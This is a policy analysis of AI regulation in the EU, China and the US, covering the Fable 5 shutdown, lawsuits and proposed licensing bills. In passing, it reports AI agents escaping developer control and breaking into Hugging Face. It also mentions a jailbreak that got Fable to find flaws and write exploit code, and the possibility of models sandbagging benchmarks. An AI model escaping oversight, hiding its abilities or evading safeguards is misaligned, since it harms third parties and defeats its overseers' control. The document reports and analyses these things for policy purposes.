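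Fines can be much higher in the EU than in the United States. A developer with €10 billion in yearly turnover could be fined up to €300 million in the EU, but at most $1 million for a first violation in New York or Illinois.

It is less certain how effective incident reporting is. The Institute for Law & AI says OpenAI disclosed one set of events to both the AI Office and the public, but warns against concluding from this that the European duty works well. Information sent to the AI Office may still help other governments, because the EU AI Act gives European regulators a way to share it with their American counterparts.

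The Act's high-risk rules apply to systems with certain uses, such as sorting job applications, assessing who can get credit and controlling critical infrastructure, regardless of how capable the underlying model is. Before selling such a system, the provider must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and confirm that it meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Most providers will assess their own systems, but some systems, including certain ones for biometric identification, may need an outside body's approval.

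Providers must keep monitoring a high-risk system after sale. They normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for the most widespread or disruptive cases.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them that year through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Systems for listed uses such as hiring now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into products that already need safety checks, such as machinery, has until 2 August 2028. The delay gives standards bodies time to finish the technical standards that companies need in order to show compliance. It also leaves people affected by these systems without the new protections for longer.

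### China and Australia

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to those used only for research or within a company. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

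In practice, providers wait for the authorities to review and accept their material before launch, although the process is officially called "filing". By the end of March 2025, the regulator had accepted 346 services.

Chinese technical standards set numerical pass marks for these assessments. The provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit stops a provider from passing with a service that refuses almost everything.

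This is the clearest requirement to pass a test in any of these laws, but most of the test concerns content. Forbidden material includes calls to overthrow the political system, discrimination and violations of privacy. A service could pass without anyone measuring how well its model can find software flaws. China has shown that a government can require hundreds of services to get approval before launch, but its experience provides much less evidence about how to judge abilities that could cause a catastrophe.

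After launch, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities, who can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

Australia considered a law closer to the European one. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including tests before release and monitoring afterwards. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 instead relied on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute, without setting a date for the guardrails.

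### Which models count?

The American state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of what it can do. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer.

The laws count the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes that the developer makes. If a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10^25, just below the threshold. If it later uses another 2 × 10^25 to improve the model, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version counts as a frontier model.

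The law counts later training toward its threshold, so a company cannot avoid the law by splitting training into stages. A model whose total training stays below the threshold is still outside the law's definition. If Anthropic's figures include later training in the way the law does, most of its 2026 models are in this group.

Anthropic might still be a frontier developer because of other models, but that would not make SB 53's rules cover its smaller ones. California's requirements for frameworks, pre-release reports and incident reports apply to a company's frontier models. A company could therefore be subject to SB 53 without the law requiring it to publish a safety report on its best model. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but doing so for such a model would again be voluntary.

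Whistleblower protection is broader and covers dangers from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the threshold. A safety employee could lawfully warn the attorney general about a catastrophic risk from a model that the company did not have to report on publicly.

Another gap involves distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. The state laws do not specify whether the larger model's computation counts towards the smaller model's total. New York's original act defined the technique, but the rewritten version does not mention it. European Commission guidelines count computation used to generate training data, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold through distillation.

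A computing threshold lets developers know early whether the law will apply, because they can estimate before training starts how much computing a model will need. With a threshold based on ability, someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law required tests. A computing threshold also exempts universities and start-ups that train only small models.

But training computation is a poor measure of danger when methods improve quickly. Anthropic attributes most of the recent growth in its models' abilities to better algorithms, so a model can become more dangerous without using more computation. Outsiders also struggle to check how much computation a developer used. Anthropic found that public estimates of its training computation had usually been too high, so observers may have assumed that the law covered models it did not.

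California's legislature expected the definition to become outdated. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update it, taking into account whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust definitions by regulation, but under the final law the legislature must pass an amendment each time.

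Lowering the threshold to 10^25, as in Europe, would cover more models but could have the same problem in a few years. The Commission's power to designate a model based on its abilities is a more lasting solution, but it gives companies less certainty, and regulators need enough information about a model to know whether to designate it.

### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused the company of skipping safeguards that its own framework required at that level. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding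 its abilities.

OpenAI replied that they were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on indirect ones. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for autonomous work.

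OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the wording in the system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, thought the wording was clear. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but has no similar exception for failing to follow a framework. A court might therefore have to decide what OpenAI's framework required, though its ruling would not establish whether the model was safe. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

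The Hugging Face break-in did not trigger California's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can also count, but only if this demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in at another company can fall outside every part of this definition. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have applied either.

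In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose confidential information. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Governor Newsom had signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards by early October, but does not name them.

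On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in, using older laws. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its heading. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it had strict controls.

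OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Not all of these incidents were attacks on outsiders. The state wants each defendant to pay $2,500 for every violation it proves. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, but it could count violations differently.

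The other remedies Bonta seeks could matter more. He wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported. A court order could impose specific testing rules that SB 53 does not contain, but those rules would bind only OpenAI. The company objects that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

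The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is also using older law to investigate Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* described the inquiry as the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported. A coalition of 15 state attorneys general has separately asked OpenAI for information about the break-in.

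The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a law specific to AI. This gives some legal force to voluntary commitments, because a company that advertises careful testing but doesn't do it may be deceiving its customers. The agency can also investigate models below any computing threshold. But a deception case depends on what a company told people, so it would be harder to bring against a company that promised little. An unfairness case does not need a broken promise, but the FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. The people most at risk from a dangerous model may never have been customers of the company that made it.

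## What happened when the US government vetted models without a new law?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to switch off two AI models three days after their release. The same month, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 after the White House asked it to do so before the launch. Congress had passed no law requiring AI companies to test their models. Anthropic's public model was back within three weeks, and OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available two weeks after the limited release. By mid-October the government had still not published the framework it wrote for reviewing later models.

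### From compulsory reports to voluntary tests

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, their protection of the model's weights and the results of their red-teaming. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It did not give officials the power to stop a release. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the department never finished the regulation.

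The government continued to test models under agreements with developers. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* recounts that Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements with CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 brought the number of developers to five, and CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. According to NIST, the agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part. But a developer could decline a test, and CAISI had no power to delay a release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

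### Executive Order 14409

Anthropic's Claude Mythos increased the pressure for government review in the spring of 2026. Officials argued for weeks over how restrictive and mandatory a testing programme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reported that in late May the White House had a draft order ready and had invited leading AI executives to the signing, but abruptly postponed it. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, but some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June set the limit at 30 days.

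The signed order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to design a voluntary process for frontier models, unlike the approval system for drugs. Its section on these models expressly gives no authority for compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together.

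The order sets no limit on how long trusted partners may have a model before everyone else, so the public could wait longer than 30 days, although news reports often described the 30 days as a period before public release.

A benchmark of abilities can cover a dangerous model that the state laws may miss because it took little computation to train. But this benchmark measures only hacking, so it would not cover a model that hacked poorly but could help someone make a biological weapon.

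The order also leaves agencies' powers under other laws intact. It created no licence for AI models, but ten days later the Commerce Department demanded one under export law.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were possible.

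On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter lacked specific details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw.

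Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but disputed that the results were dangerous. Its staff tried the same tasks on other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model they tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models. Anthropic argued that if every company had to withdraw models over findings like this, almost all new releases would stop.

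The comparison is good evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence that Fable's safeguards were sound. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable was the same underlying model, so only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. An official could reasonably worry that a gap found so soon after launch meant there were others.

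Anthropic answered that Amazon's technique got only into a safety margin built into its filters. These filters, called classifiers, are smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic had set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from getting serious help with an attack.

The administration said Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In July, members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reported. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said such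 assessments were the job of CAISI, another part of the department.

Anthropic says CAISI tested the safeguards Fable had before the shutdown and those it had afterwards, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order, though they could still have thought the remaining risk was too high. According to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments, which leaves outsiders with little evidence for judging the safeguards.

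On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, and Anthropic's foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". This limited release brought Mythos 5 back before Fable 5, which had more safeguards. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked more of the harmless requests made during ordinary programming, which Opus 4.8 would answer instead of Fable. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests.

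### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked the company to limit the release. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities, and that they wanted to be sure of the safeguards.

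On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had expected that it might need to release the model in stages, but not that officials would approve each customer. In OpenAI's own tests, the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell below the company's "Critical" level for hacking. Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*.

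OpenAI cooperated but objected to the process becoming permanent, arguing that such limits keep the best tools from ordinary users and the people who defend computer systems. The Commerce Department approved a wider release after more testing, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*, and OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). This suggests that the review did more than delay the model. But outsiders can't tell whether the changes made it safer, because there is no public list of them.

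### The secret framework

Trump's June order gave agencies until 1 August to finish the benchmark and the voluntary framework. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was ready but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The administration had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It had not done so by 13 October either, two weeks after Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord.

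There are good reasons to keep some of the benchmark secret. A developer that knows the exact test can train a model to do well on it, or to do just badly enough to avoid being covered by the framework. Test tasks based on real weaknesses in power grids or banks would also help attackers. De Mooy, a policy consultant and one of the framework's critics, accepts that the details of the benchmark should be classified and that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable in principle.

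De Mooy objects that the government has kept the rules secret as well as the tests. For decades, officials running American export controls have kept their assessment methods classified but published the thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so a company could work out whether it needed a licence. De Mooy wants the government to publish the kinds of ability that make an AI model "covered" and the standard of evidence it applies, so that a developer can predict during training whether it will face a review.

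The time limit is also unclear. The order allows the government "up to 30 days" but does not specify when the period begins, whether officials can extend it or what happens when it ends. De Mooy proposes a fixed maximum, after which the company may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. That would protect companies from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline, so the limit would have to be long enough for serious tests.

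There is also no known way to appeal. A company that disagrees with a decision can negotiate, but it has no published standard to argue from and no independent body to hear the case. Organisations that want early access also lack both. By August roughly 100 had access, with no published criteria for choosing them. Early access helps a bank or hospital repair its systems before attackers get similar tools, but can also give a business a lead over its competitors.

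Large developers have an advantage here because they can deal with officials directly. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) writes that a coalition from the left and right called for the framework's publication, and that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Those developers especially need to know the rules in advance because they cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights.

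### Was the scheme still voluntary?

Anthropic could not lawfully ignore the June order, so the scheme was at least partly mandatory for the company. But no law had specified beforehand what Anthropic had to test or what result it needed.

OpenAI's case is less clear. Fortune (2026) reported that the company described its limited release as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. OpenAI had begun working with the administration on the release before Anthropic's shutdown, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation. But by the time the White House made its request, the industry knew what the Commerce Department could do.

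Kessler spelled out the threat in July, when a congressman asked whether the government had the authority to make the next company come forward "voluntarily". Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in Trump's order.

A threat like this can work even if the government rarely carries it out. Suppose, using invented figures, that a review costs a company $50 million in delayed sales and a shutdown after release would cost it $400 million. The company should accept the review if that lowers the chance of a shutdown by more than 12.5 percentage points. A sudden shutdown is likely to cost a large developer far more than a short delay, so even a small risk of a shutdown could be enough to persuade it to accept a review.

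Cooperating with the US government did not fully protect Anthropic. The government helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the Commerce Department still acted against the model three days after the launch. A review is less useful to a company if the government can still take the model off the market after it passes.

The threat also depends on whether the courts would uphold it. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the legal basis novel. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its weights or source code. It also treated access over the internet as an export, although it had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one. It relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries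 to restrict foreigners everywhere. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. A ruling that remote access is not an export would weaken the government's control over models that companies run on their own computers.

Kessler defended the speed of the procedure. The department had used an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs a licence, and he said such letters do not need other departments' formal agreement. He also doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security". Speed is valuable if a model is giving hostile governments new ways to attack. But Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that private letters were replacing open rules that apply equally to all.

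The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the June order "voluntary in form", while Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the result as a "de facto" licensing system. Conner's description fits American companies with models as capable as Mythos, because they would take a serious risk by refusing a review, but it fits less capable models poorly, since the government has shown little interest in stopping them. The scheme also lacks much of what makes ordinary licensing predictable. A drug company, for example, knows what evidence the FDA wants, gets a decision with reasons and can challenge it.

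### Acting after release

The Fable case shows that a government can quickly stop a model that a company runs on its own computers, and that doing so can cut off people the order doesn't target. Lutnick's order concerned foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too, including security teams that were using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems. Anthropic could have kept serving some customers if it had been able to verify nationality. An order aimed at the reported technique might have done even less harm, because Anthropic could have blocked that technique while most users carried on.

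Much of the harm from such a shutdown falls on customers, especially those who have built the model into their work. De Mooy points out that hospitals, banks and universities learned without warning that a government decision could cut off an important supplier. Restricting GPT-5.6 caused less disruption because few customers had started using it. This is a reason to settle doubts before release, although everyone outside the approved group still had to wait for a better tool.

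Tests before release would not have settled every doubt about Fable. Several teams had already tested its safeguards at length, and Amazon's report still led to a new classifier. This is why checks after release are useful. But the government and Anthropic had not agreed how to decide whether a newly discovered jailbreak required a small repair, a temporary limit or a complete shutdown. If any jailbreak were enough for a shutdown, hardly any model could stay in use.

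Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily someone could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same. It might score higher for ease of use, since Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The proposal did not specify how to combine the four scores, so a company and a regulator could agree on all of them and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model.

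## How would compulsory approval before release work, and what could go wrong?

Under compulsory approval, a company would submit its model to an authority and could release it only with permission. No US law requires this for AI, but several proposals in Congress in December 2026 would require it or come close. Any such review will sometimes hold back a safe model or pass a dangerous one, and making it stricter would reduce the second mistake but increase the first. The review would also depend on immature tests, and officials could misuse their power to refuse approval.

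### The proposals in Congress

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy had released an outline of their SAFE AI Act two weeks earlier, and a discussion draft followed. The SAFE AI Act would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Jay Obernolte introduced in July.

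*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares those three. The table also includes the American AI Security Act, which MeriTalk describes, and a draft bill that Anthropic sent to members of Congress, which Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

| Proposal | Who tests | At what stage | Who can block release | Review deadline | If the reviewer is late |
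|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Before release | A new Commerce Department regulator, by withholding approval | None reported | The company still needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Before internal or external deployment | Commerce Secretary | None reported | Not reported |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Continuing reviews | Commerce Department; by emergency order in the July version | None reported | Release does not wait for approval |
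| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA) | Before first release, and before deployment of a substantially modified model | The government, through NSA recommendations | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | The company may release the model |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Regular reviews | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | None reported | Release goes ahead unless a judge halts it |

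Only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing system. The American AI Security Act is close to one, but a company can release its model if the government doesn't decide in time. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet safety standards set by the government, whereas the FRONTIER Act has no binding federal standards. Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, a company could release a model unless the government intervened to stop it.

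The SAFE AI Act would also apply earliest in a model's life, since it covers use inside the company. CAISI could limit how fast a developer increases its models' abilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills they compare, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

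According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Trahan's revision sets a minimum that states could exceed, while the July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties in several areas. The revision also adds audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision.

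Anthropic's draft bill would let a judge halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that these conditions could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now.

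Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined much stronger proposals. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that they include letting the government block unsafe models and giving independent evaluators access like an employee's. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

OpenAI asked Congress on 9 September for common protocols for tests and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules on incident reports, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The company also asked for compulsory monitoring for misalignment, prompt written notice when a model gets round security controls, and "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment. Such a gate amounts to licensing if the government judges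 the results, but not if the company does. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023.

Other members of Congress have proposed quite different controls:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 that the Energy Department test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a duty to hand over code, training data and weights on request.
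- Representative Pramila Jayapal would license companies as well as models. Under her framework, set out in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years.
- Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act concerns models already in use. Companies would have to be able to shut their systems down, and the Homeland Security Department could order them to do so after certain incidents. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.
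- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

In September, Senate leaders of both parties discussed a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the main dispute was over who would run the tests.

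Democrats take control of both houses in January, but President Trump could veto a bill. In September he suggested that existing powers were enough (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If everyone voted, overriding a veto would take up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. In early December, AP found no consensus on which ideas could end up in a final law.

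### One model under the American AI Security Act

Suppose the American AI Security Act is in force and an imaginary company, Larkspur, wants to release a new model. On 1 March it gives the NSA access to the model, along with information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA examines whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make a chemical, biological or radiological weapon.

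By 31 March, when the first 30 days end, the NSA has found that the model is good at breaking into industrial control systems. It has not finished the biological tests, so it takes the 30-day extension. On 20 April it recommends that Larkspur block certain hacking requests and give the full model only to vetted security companies. Larkspur generally has to carry out such recommendations before it can deploy the model, so it spends two weeks building the new filter and releases the model on 4 May, 64 days after submission.

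If the NSA had not completed the required review by 30 April, Larkspur could have released the model without any recommendations. This deadline protects companies from a regulator that never answers. But an overworked agency could let a dangerous model through, or issue sweeping recommendations on the last day to avoid losing control.

Under a similar rule in a 1938 American law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. When a company applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey doubted the evidence of its safety. She repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Doctors abroad then discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a company had to wait for the FDA's approval, however long the decision took.

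Larkspur would have to return to the NSA for approval before deploying a substantially modified version. The Commerce Department's regulations would need to define "substantially". If every small update counted, the company could spend most of the year under review. If hardly any did, it could submit a modest model and improve it afterwards with little further review.

The review would also come too late to prevent a break-in like the one at Hugging Face if Larkspur's staff were already testing the model in February.

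### How often would a review get it wrong?

Suppose companies submit 20 models a year, of which one is dangerous. The regulator's test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. These are invented numbers, because nobody knows the real ones. The regulator blocks every model that the test flags, with these average results per year:

| | Blocked | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
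| Dangerous models | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Safe models | 1.9 | 17.1 | 19 |
| All models | 2.7 | 17.3 | 20 |

Only about 30% of the blocked models are dangerous (0.8 out of 2.7). This happens even with a test that seems accurate, because safe models are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. A dangerous model gets through about once every five years.

The regulator could give flagged models a second test with the same accuracy and block only those that fail both. If the two tests' errors are independent, the regulator would block 0.64 dangerous models and 0.19 safe ones a year, so 77% of blocked models would be dangerous. But it would release 0.36 dangerous models a year instead of 0.2. Two tests with similar questions would probably share many errors, which would reduce the benefit.

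Whether to block a model depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *M* the harm from releasing a dangerous model and *D* the harm from holding back a safe one. The expected harm is *pM* if the model is released and (1 − *p*)*D* if it is blocked. Blocking therefore does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *D*/(*D* + *M*).

Suppose blocking a safe model costs society $200 million in lost sales and other benefits, while releasing a dangerous one costs $10 billion. The regulator should then block any model with more than about a 2% chance of being dangerous. Without a test, each of the 20 models has a 5% chance, so the regulator should block them all. After the test, a flagged model has a 30% chance of being dangerous and a model that passes has about a 1.2% chance. It is then reasonable to release the models that pass, which are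 most of them.

If a dangerous release costs only $1 billion, the threshold for blocking a model rises to about 17%. Without a test, a regulator should then approve every model, so the test is useful because it identifies the few to block. At $300 million, the threshold is 40%, and the regulator should approve even flagged models, so the test makes no difference.

The same costs determine how strict the test should be. A stricter version might catch 95% of dangerous models but flag 40% of safe ones. Each year it would prevent 0.15 more dangerous releases and hold back 5.7 more safe models. It would be worth using only if a dangerous release costs more than 38 times as much as holding back a safe model, or $7.6 billion in this example. Someone who fears a catastrophe and someone who expects moderate damage can therefore want different tests even if they agree on every error rate.

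Reviews also delay the models that pass. If each of the 20 reviews costs $50 million in lost time, that adds $1 billion a year. With the original test, the system then pays for itself only if a dangerous release would cost more than about $1.7 billion.

### Are the tests and the testers good enough?

A real regulator would have to guess what share of models is dangerous, which the example above sets at one in 20. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA, and Carson Ezell raise this problem in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system that requires a minimum of experiments and makes the licence depend on them. They think simply copying this system would suit frontier AI poorly, partly because people cannot attach reliable probabilities to some of the harms.

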